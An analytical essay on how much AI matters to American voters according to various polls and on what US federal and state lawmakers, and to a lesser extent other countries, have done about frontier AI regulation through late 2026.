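How much AI appears to matter to voters depends a good deal on how pollsters sort their answers. "My job is going to a chatbot" could count towards AI, unemployment or the economy. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* describes a survey with much narrower categories, in which inflation, "economy" and "cost of living" were separate entries. Inflation ranked first in every wave with only 6.1% to 7.5%. A score of 1% or 2% is still small, but it looks less like indifference when the top score is 7% than when it is 22%.

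Pew asked 1,793 adults which one issue they would most like their local candidates for Congress to talk about, and 2% named technology or AI. Crime also got 2%, while education and the environment got 1% each. The economy got 27%, and another 27% of respondents had no answer.

Pew gave the other half of its sample, 1,761 people, a list of issues in the same week. Of this half, 19% chose health care and 5% chose education, compared with 4% and 1% on the open question. People answering an open question name issues already on their minds, and a list also reminds them of others they care about. AI was not on the list, and the write-in answers that Pew left unclassified amounted to 3%. AI would probably have scored more than 2% if Pew had listed it, but how much more is hard to guess, since health care gained 15 points and education only four.

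The top issues stay much the same when polls let people name several. In December 2025, AP-NORC (2025) let 1,146 adults name up to five problems for the government to work on in the coming year, and the most common answers were economic issues, immigration, personal finance and health care.

### A low rank that is rising fast

David Shor's polling firm, Blue Rose Research, which tests messages for Democrats, uses a method called maxdiff. Respondents typically see a few issues at a time and choose the most and least important. A statistical model then uses many such choices to give each issue a score. Because respondents can't call every issue important, the scores are harder to inflate than ratings.

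In Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the past year. A second Blue Rose slide deck, *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), ranked it 30th of 40 in March and also described it as the fastest riser. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* listed guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion among the issues AI had overtaken. Those five are half of the ten issues ranked below AI.

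*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, called the Blue Rose report a Democratic Party messaging document because the report's last slide identifies which rhetoric about AI wins support for Democrats. The criticism is persuasive about the firm's questions on jobs and corporate profits, some of which set a sympathetic option against an unattractive one. It is less persuasive about the ranking, because a firm that wanted Democrats to campaign on AI would be unlikely to place it 29th.

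The ranking describes the average respondent, while elections also depend on minorities who vote on a single issue. Abortion ranked below AI, but many Americans have chosen candidates because of abortion and few have yet done so because of AI. The ranking also doesn't show how far apart the issues are, so the 29th could be close behind the 20th or far behind it.

YouGov changed the question format of its tracker *Most important issues facing the US* in June 2025. Respondents had first rated each issue and then chosen among those they had rated equally high. Since the change, they have chosen from a single list. A rise or fall in any issue's priority across that date may come from the new format, so the tracker is a poor guide to how AI's priority changed between 2023 and 2026.

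### Ratings, where every issue can be important

AP-NORC asked respondents to rate issues in its last priorities poll before the election. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported that 35% of 1,119 adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. These figures add up to 337%, so respondents rated more than three of the five issues most important on average, and the 35% is the share for whom AI is one concern among several.

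Gallup also asked registered voters in October to rate issues, and 30% said data center construction was extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for Iran. The economy, health care and Iran ranked highest, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). The Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (2026) likewise reported that costs and Iran were the issues voters of both parties wanted the next Congress to work on.

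Support for rules was as high as ever in these weeks. EconoTimes cited a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% wanted independent safety standards for AI even if the standards slowed development. That was more than twice the share who called AI one of their most important issues.

Voters can also be concerned about AI without considering it a priority. Pew found that 49% of adults were very concerned about the role of AI in the economy, while 2% named the subject when asked what candidates should discuss. Concern is easy to express, and sometimes the question itself produces it. In a March survey by Blue Rose, 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year, and 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. Taken literally, the answers are inconsistent, since anyone who fears losing a job to AI also fears losing a job. Mentioning AI seems to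 have added some worry.

### What voters said in November 2026

Pollsters asked about AI or data centers in several surveys around the 3 November election, and their results gave journalists very different numbers to choose from. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) collects three of the results. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports another from Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal.

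| Survey | Subject | Type of question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers | Rate its importance to your vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major (23% crucial, 33% major) |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers | Rate its importance to your vote | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, paid for by OpenAI | Data centers | Name the most important issue in your vote | 3%, 14th of 15 issues |
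| Cygnal | AI | Say what drove your vote | 1%, the lowest of the options |

These results conflict less than they seem to. NBC and AP let people call any number of issues crucial, and similar shares chose that answer for AI, 23% and about 25%. The AP surveyed about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), so sampling error is a minor concern. NBC's 56% is higher because it also includes people who chose "major". TrueDot and Cygnal counted only the main reason for a vote, so a person who ranked AI second out of fifteen issues was not counted.

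AI ranked well behind the leading issues in all of these polls. In the NBC poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement, and 56% AI and data centers.

The rows also cover different subjects. A vote against data centers may have nothing to do with fear of powerful AI. When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, 23% said higher electricity bills, 15% said harms from AI and 15% said strain on the power grid. Only Cygnal's 1%, of the four results, is about AI alone, and it covers jobs, schools and chatbots as well as catastrophe.

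Buchanan also reported that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers, even though the AI industry had played almost no part in their choice of candidate. TrueDot found a similar but smaller gap between the 10% who chose data centers as a priority for Washington in 2027 and the 3% who had voted mainly on them.

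### TrueDot's experiment

TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and randomly split them into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% said that data centers had influenced their vote.

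The survey assigned the versions at random, so the two halves should have held nearly the same opinions. With about 976 people in each half, sampling alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 4 or 5 points. The wording therefore caused most or all of the 24-point gap. The effect may be larger, since the 33% includes anyone who reported any influence, while the 57% leaves out those who would have said "a little".

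The direct question asks how much influence data centers had, which assumes they had some. A polite or hurried respondent will choose something in the middle, and Lundry's explanation is that many people will give an issue some credit when asked how much it mattered. The yes-or-no question makes it easier to answer "no", but it may give too low a figure because people who were influenced slightly may also answer "no". I would therefore treat 33% and 57% as rough limits rather than 33% as the true figure.

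The survey's sponsor could have chosen very different headlines, because one week's sample put the importance of data centers at 57%, 33%, 23% or 3%, depending on the question. The 23% came from a question about what had affected people's votes.

NBC's rating question has the same form as TrueDot's direct question, and its 56% is almost the same as TrueDot's 57%. If NBC had asked a yes-or-no question first, with the same effect as in the experiment, its figure would have been about 32%. This is only a guess, because exit polls interview actual voters and NBC asked about AI as well as data centers. The "crucial" answers are probably less inflated, since people who are only being agreeable can choose milder options. The experiment has little bearing on the 3% and the 1%, because people who must name one issue cannot rate every issue as important.

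The same inflation presumably affects every issue that pollsters rate, including the cost of living at 89%. The order of issues is therefore more trustworthy than any single percentage, and AI ranks low. OpenAI's sponsorship is a reason for some suspicion, since OpenAI needs data centers and benefits from a finding that few people base their vote on them. But random assignment makes the comparison between the two halves more reliable, and TrueDot's 3% is in line with the results of Pew and Cygnal, which used different questions.

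### Testing a candidate's position

Asking people what influenced them assumes that they know. A better test would be to show respondents two hypothetical candidates, randomly vary each candidate's position on AI along with party, tax policy and other traits, and count how often the AI position changes the choice. This would estimate w × d without relying on self-reported motives.

Blue Rose combined tests of more than 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos from January 2025 to March 2026 and reported that populist messages about AI raised support for Democrats more than messages on other topics did. In tests like these, researchers typically show a video to some respondents and not to others, then compare the two groups' support for a party.

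Its example video predicts that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. It promises a guaranteed new job, income protection of up to $250,000, free health care and protection from losing one's home, with corporations and billionaires paying. Many voters would like most of these promises without any mention of AI. The experiment therefore suggests that AI can be a powerful way to frame an economic promise, but it does not measure what a candidate would gain by backing safety tests for advanced models. ITIF's complaint also applies fully here, because the tests were meant to find messages that help one party.

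### Whether low salience is a lack of awareness

Low awareness of AI's dangers does not seem to fully explain why voters give the issue little weight. If it did, the argument from the gap would be much weaker. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and did not put AI in their top two.

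Only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two issues. That is roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Because of rounding, the 7% could be anywhere from 4% to 11%, but anywhere in that range, people who had heard of the gravest danger and believed in it were little more likely than others to make AI a priority. Not having heard of the danger does not seem to be why so few of them did.

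That is hard to reconcile with a settled belief that everyone may die, and the 27% probably includes many people who said "likely" without thinking about it much. A deeper understanding might still make AI matter more to them. Others may believe it but expect it long after the next election. Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs lean towards a related explanation, that a danger stays theoretical to people until they see its effects in their own lives. In their poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but did not oppose a ban in software engineering and manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. Some voters may also think no candidate would do anything about the danger. TrueDot found that 28% of voters said "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the data centers themselves.

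These explanations call for different remedies, and a conventional awareness campaign would address only shallow belief. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI needs to know how representatives voted, or needs a candidate who takes a distinct position. A voter who thinks the danger is remote may need an event to make it seem immediate. Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI matter more to voters. Jain compared AI with abortion, where polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but not how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 once it happened.

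Salience is also relative, so an issue can rank lower among voters' concerns even when people worry about it just as much. The share of adults who were very concerned about gas prices rose from 34% in January 2026 to 56% in July, as the war with Iran pushed up the price of oil. More information about AI would not have stopped gas prices from competing with it for voters' attention.

Data centers are the best evidence on the other side. *Most Americans know little about data centers, poll finds* (Aton, 2025) reported in December 2025 that most people were barely paying attention to them. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* described a POLITICO poll in which many respondents said they knew little about data centers, though nearly half expected them to become a local campaign issue within five years. The share of voters who were "very aware" of data center construction then rose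 from 37% in February to 45% in May, according to the Rainey Center, and by November about a quarter of voters called AI data centers crucial to their vote. Awareness and salience rose together in less than a year, as supporters of awareness campaigns would hope to see with AI risk. But extinction risk, unlike data centers, doesn't put a building near people's homes or a charge on their electricity bills.

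## What Congress and the US states have enacted

Legislators have little reason to hurry on an issue that is a low priority for voters, and Congress has not hurried. In early December 2026, no federal statute required a company to test an advanced AI model, report an accident involving one or let an outsider check its safety work. Some states had gone further. California's rules for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, had been in force for eleven months, and New York's were due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

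### Federal action from 2023 to 2025

Between September and December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums where senators heard from technology executives, researchers and union leaders. A report followed, but no bill. Its main recommendation was that Congress spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and building safeguards around it (Jalonick, 2024). Schumer and his three co-authors left the ordinary committees to write the rules.

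Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, call the secrecy a consequential mistake. They run an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and objected to the closed sessions in a letter to Schumer at the time. Open sessions might have shown voters which senators resisted rules. But House committees held public hearings on AI in the same year as the closed sessions, including one where Hickok testified, and those produced no law on advanced AI either.

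The White House acted faster. On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the government demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, its protections against theft and the results of its safety tests. The order did not require models to pass any test. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. State legislators later used the 10²⁶ threshold in their own laws.

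A late 2024 bill in the U.S. Congress, S. 5616, would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and rented computing power. It expired without passing when that Congress ended in January 2025.

The clearest federal statute on AI, the Take It Down Act, concerns a different harm. Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, after the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gives online platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that the Senate passed a bill in January 2026 to let victims of such images sue, but the House still had not passed it in August. A bill against deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates had only been introduced. So even where the victims are easy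 to picture and hardly anyone defends the conduct, Congress has enacted one law and left other bills unfinished.

### The attempts to stop the states

In May 2025 the House passed a large budget bill by 215 to 214. One clause would have stopped the states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, later said she had not known about the clause.

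The clause was an extreme form of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress usually preempts state rules to replace them with a national one, but this clause would have replaced them with "essentially nothing", according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors wrote to Congress in protest. In the Senate, supporters cut its length from ten years to five, but the compromise failed, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

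The Senate's vote to remove the preemption clause is the best example of Congress doing what polls showed the public wanted, but the 99 votes for removal certainly overstate how many senators firmly opposed preemption. Ted Cruz, the clause's leading supporter, voted to remove it once he had lost, and several of the 99 have since backed other versions of preemption.

Trump then acted against state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depended on judges and on how much the states feared losing money. New York's governor signed a frontier AI law little more than a week after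 the order.

In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and adopt a minimally burdensome national standard, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A Senate Republican bill on the same subject would have added a program in the Department of Energy to study the risks of frontier AI, including loss of control.

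### What state law makes a developer do

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first frontier AI bill, in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky, and warned that it could give the public a false sense of security. He also asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, the experts recommended that the state focus on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

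State Senator Scott Wiener followed that advice closely in his second attempt, SB 53. It dropped the outside audits, the state board and the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely, all from his first bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

New York also scaled back its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

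Illinois legislators passed a third frontier law, SB 315, in the spring of 2026. In June, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), from the law firm DLA Piper, said that Governor JB Pritzker was expected to sign it soon. By late July, the sponsors of a federal bill were listing it among existing state statutes.

The three laws cover nearly the same companies. A frontier developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Most of the comparison below comes from *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank.

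| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Passed in spring 2026 |
| Publish a safety framework (large developers) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
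| Pay for an outside audit (large developers) | No | No | Yes |
| Keep ownership and business details on file with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |

All three laws center on the framework. In it, a large developer must explain how it decides that a model poses a catastrophic risk, how it would reduce that risk, how it protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and who inside the company decides on release. The laws define a catastrophic risk as a risk of mass death or injury, or of about $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

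But the company writes the framework. California can fine a developer for breaking its framework, lying about it or failing to publish one, but not for promising too little in it. Most respondents to the AI Policy Institute's June survey preferred government-led standards, so the laws states have passed are closer to the less popular option.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow, because under the state laws most kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or a loss of property. For example, a developer would not have to report a theft of model weights that had not yet hurt anyone. The main exception is a model that uses deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

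The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading companies. A developer that fears bad publicity or a lawsuit after an accident may still take its published framework seriously, because a plaintiff could quote it in court.

Colorado's older law covers a different subject, AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with open misgivings. As signed, it required developers to take reasonable care against discrimination, give customers the documents they need to assess a system, publish a summary of how they manage the risk, and tell the attorney general within 90 days if they learned that a system had discriminated. In August 2025, legislators moved the start date from February to June 2026.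 Trump's December 2025 order singled out the law as a bad example.

Other states have passed smaller measures. Virginia's SB 384 orders only a study of independent verification, though earlier versions would have set up a licensing system for auditors. Connecticut now requires employers to say whether a mass layoff is related to their use of AI.

### The federal bills of 2026

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have made the main state duties federal and added a new one, requiring large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization within a year, and again every six months, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft came days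 after Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

In exchange, the draft would impose a three-year bar on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called this a "generational mistake" that would make federal law a limit on how strict states can be instead of a minimum standard. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's attention to loss of control but also opposed the bar. LawAI wrote that Congress should not pass the draft as it stood, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. Within a week, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), a leading House Democrat had undercut the draft, and the party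 was splitting between members who wanted a compromise and members who wanted sweeping rules.

Obernolte and Trahan cut the draft down. On 23 July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, among its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The sponsors' own account, Representative Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers into tiers, and each tier also carries the duties of the ones below it:

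- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, including theft of weights and loss of control, to a new under secretary of commerce.
- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years, would also publish and obey a safety framework that met federal minimum requirements, and undergo an independent audit every year.
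- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also keep a licensed verifier permanently on hand, with access to unredacted records.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the secretary of commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only with a new finding. Fines would be up to $10 million a day for each violation. The secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

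These powers go well beyond anything the states have enacted. But the bill's test for adequate precautions is weaker than the powers suggest, because it requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that this leaves the first release decision with companies that have a strong incentive to release. The developer would also hire its own verifier, much as companies hire their own accountants. The sponsors seem aware of this potential conflict of interest, since they would have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry.

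Reaction was warmer than in June. In a collection of endorsements on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, called the bill the "strongest ai safety proposal to date" and praised its narrower preemption.

Public alarm about AI in September 2026 led more members of Congress to call for legislation. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026), from Representative Lori Trahan's office, reproduces a letter in which ten House members, three of them Republicans, asked their leaders to move AI bills at once. They mentioned "dozens of bipartisan bills" that committees had already approved. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill.

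That month Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Reason magazine, which opposes the bill, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain precursor traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Casar has since named a narrower goal for the next Congress, a ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI).

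Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the Sanders–Casar bill had become law by early December, and both will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends on 3 January 2027. Their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026) reports that the incoming majority thinks AI is developing so fast that action is needed.

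AI is already an issue in the contest for the Senate leadership, in which Chris Van Hollen is challenging Schumer. In a letter released on 19 November, John Hickenlooper told both candidates that the Senate was "acting too slowly" and asked for a plan on day one that included considering a ban on recursive self-improvement (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen responded by promising mandatory independent evaluation of the leading AI companies and liability for the risks they create (Giella (2026), in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). Hickenlooper would hardly have made his request in a leadership race unless he thought his colleagues cared about the issue.

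### Six measures, scored

Pollsters have found majority support for each measure below under at least one wording, though fewer respondents support a halt when they can choose binding standards instead. "Proposed" means that a federal bill contains the measure, and "absent" means that none of the three state frontier laws contains it.

| Measure | Federal | States |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Proposed; reviews are voluntary | Partly law: developers publish their risk assessments, but no state sets a test to pass |
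| Incident reporting | Proposed | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027 |
| Outside audits | Proposed | Partly law: only Illinois requires them |
| A federal agency | Proposed | Does not apply; New York and Illinois make developers file details with state agencies |
| A pause | Proposed | Absent |
| A ban on superintelligence | Proposed | Absent |

None of the six is federal law. The Commerce Department already has a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it works with companies that volunteer and cannot order a developer to do anything, so I scored the agency as "proposed".

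Measures listed as "proposed" also differ widely in their chances of becoming law. Incident reporting and audits are in a bill with sponsors from both parties and some support from industry. The pause and the ban on superintelligence depend on a bill whose lead sponsors are two of the most left-wing members of Congress. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could stop one company's model for a few months, which is much narrower than the general pause that the Future of Life Institute asked about.

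### Where bills stop

Preemption has done the most visible damage. Most Republican leaders and much of the industry want a single national rule, while safety groups and many Democrats refuse to trade working state laws for a federal promise. Each version of the trade has been narrower in subject than the one before:

| Proposal | What states could no longer do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Budget bill clause, 2025 | Enforce laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Ten years, later five |
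| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Specifically regulate the development of AI models | Three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Add duties for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting | No end date |

The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate how people use AI and to protect children, but it would permanently displace the core of all three state frontier AI laws. Whether that is a fair trade depends on enforcement. A federal audit, if carried out, is worth more than a state law that doesn't require one, but Illinois already requires an audit. If a later administration declined to enforce the federal law, state attorneys general who had opted in could still sue over violations, but their legislatures could not pass stronger rules.

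Public opinion does little to settle whether Congress or the states should regulate AI, because about as many voters in the December 2025 Fox News poll chose the states as chose Congress. Most of them have probably never considered the question, so another ten points of support for "regulation" would not resolve it.

Committees stop far more bills than votes do, usually by never taking them up. The chair decides what the committee considers, and a broad bill may need several chairs to take it up. The June draft covered layoffs, cybersecurity and free speech as well as model safety, and would also have renewed a law on sharing cyber threat information whose renewal was already stalled by an unrelated dispute. Narrowing the draft into the FRONTIER Act removed much of that difficulty. House leaders must still schedule a bill after it clears committee, and Saxena's eleven bills were waiting for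 that in September.

Several senators want a new committee on AI to bypass the existing ones. Hickenlooper suggested a select committee, Senator Ruben Gallego urged Senate leaders to establish one from the start of the next Congress (*Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*), and Van Hollen prefers a joint committee with the House. Most select and joint committees can investigate but cannot send a bill to the floor, so unless the Senate gives the new one that power, it may repeat the experience of the 2023 forums.

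Most bills in the Senate also need 60 of 100 votes to end debate, so a minority can block them indefinitely by filibuster. Most frontier safety bills have stalled before reaching that stage, but the filibuster will matter in 2027. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 seats, at least four short of 60. Budget bills are exempt, which is why the ban on state AI laws was put in one and linked to broadband money to make it look like a budget matter. A duty to audit AI models would be much harder to present that way.

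Finally, a president or governor can veto a bill. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul used the possibility of a veto to weaken the RAISE Act. Weakening a bill this way is less noticeable than vetoing it and perhaps more common. Overriding a veto by Trump, who still opposed regulation in September, would take 67 senators, so Democrats with 56 seats would need eleven Republicans.

### Is "limited" a fair word?

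Public support for caution has had at most a limited effect on federal law. The federal government requires less of frontier developers now than it did in 2024, when Biden's executive order made them report their test results. Federal rules on advanced AI shrank overall during two years in which polls showed support of 70% or more for regulation.

State AI laws are limited more in what they require than in whom they reach. Every leading American developer does business in California, and any safety framework a company must publish there can be read anywhere. Three of the largest states have now written nearly the same duties into law, and members of Congress have copied them into federal bills. But no state requires a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, which is the kind of rule most Americans say they want.

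Congress's decisions have matched public opinion most clearly when the majority wanted it to leave something alone. Nearly every stage of the legislative process favors doing nothing, so defenders of state AI laws had to win only once in July 2025, while supporters of a safety law have to win at every stage. The Take It Down Act is the exception. It dealt with a narrow subject, had sympathetic victims and was supported by the president. In the same month that eleven AI bills were waiting for the floor, the House passed a bill on the energy costs of data centers, the one AI issue that had been rising quickly among voters' concerns. The bill would only require state regulators to consider charging data centers the full cost of the power they need.

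California offers the closest thing to a natural test of whether public opinion was the obstacle. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in the same month that the joint poll found a clear majority of voters in favor of it, then signed SB 53 a year later. There is no sign that Californians had become much more worried in between, since national support for regulating AI was flat over the same period. But the new bill asked much less of companies, and the governor had new advice from his experts. This fits the view that resistance from industry and officials held the law back more than public ignorance did. The evidence is limited to two bills in one state, however, and the experts' report informed the governor, so a lack of information may also have mattered.

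## Opinion and law in the United Kingdom, the European Union and other countries

Britons and Germans give nearly the same answer when pollsters ask whether AI requires regulation, yet the European Union (EU) has had rules for the most capable models since August 2025 and the United Kingdom still has none. Something other than public opinion explains the difference. This comparison is useful because American evidence alone can't show how a different legislature would have responded to the same public opinion.

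### What Britons tell pollsters

The best British figures come from two surveys by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Modhvadia's *How do people feel about AI?* reports that both surveys used random probability samples. The first ran around the turn of 2023, as ChatGPT was becoming famous, and the second in November 2024. Between them, the share who said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI rose from 62% to 72% (Ada Lovelace Institute, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI*, 2025). The second survey had 3,513 respondents, and the researchers took care to include people whom polls often miss, such as those with low incomes or few digital skills (Ada Lovelace Institute, *How do people feel about AI?*, 2025).

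A ten-point rise is too large to be sampling noise, and NatCen, the research organization that ran the second survey, found the view widespread across political orientations. But the question measures what would reassure people, not how much they want a law. A later poll by the institute on regulation itself found 89% support for making it independent, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

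ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, paid YouGov to ask 2,344 British adults about specific measures in January 2025. The results in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) fall as the measures get more drastic:

| Measure | Support |
|---|---|
| A safety regime for AI development | 87% |
| Mandatory testing of advanced models by the government's AI Security Institute | 82% |
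| Monitoring of large computing clusters | 76% |
| A licensing regime | 71% |
| A ban on AI that can recursively improve itself | 63% |
| A ban on AI smarter than humans | 60% |

ControlAI's summary does not include the questions, and YouGov's panel is opt-in. If 8% of the sample agreed with anything they were asked, as in Pew's test of American opt-in samples, genuine support for the ban on smarter-than-human AI would be about 57%. That is still a majority, but the poll did not offer a milder alternative to the ban, and in the United States offering one removed most of the ban's support.

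King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reported that seven in ten Britons were worried about AI's economic effects and one in five expected it to cause civil unrest.

### Surveys of many countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Seventy percent thought AI needed regulation, and only 43% thought existing laws were adequate to make its use safe. Support for regulation is therefore not confined to Britain and the United States, though the average hides differences between countries.

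Pew asked a different question in 25 countries in spring 2025. People were asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Across the countries, a median of 34% were more concerned and 16% were more excited, according to Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). About half of Americans were more concerned, among the highest shares in the survey. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%.

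Pew also asked how much people had heard or read about AI. About half of adults in the United States, Japan, Germany and France had heard or read a lot, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. The four countries with high awareness have very different AI laws, although Pew's question covered AI in general and not its dangers.

The polling firm Ipsos runs a yearly survey, the AI Monitor, which covered 32 countries in 2026. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) describes a public that is more cautious about AI than many others and wants more transparency than the average country does. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on the Ipsos, Pew and Melbourne surveys, finds the same divide between a sceptical Europe and North America and an optimistic Southeast Asia. Trust in government follows a similar pattern, so a public can want rules on AI but distrust the government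 that would write them. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country in Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion*, compared with an average of 54% and a share of 81% in Singapore.

### An experiment in seven countries

These surveys differ in their questions and dates. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, provide the cleanest comparison because they put the same questions to 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US in December 2025. The samples came from online panels, with quotas and weights for age, gender and education.

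Respondents first said how far they agreed that "AI requires regulation", on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were:

| Country | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| China | 5.59 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 |
| United States | 5.40 |
| Germany | 5.30 |
| Brazil | 5.28 |
| South Africa | 5.07 |
| India | 4.77 |

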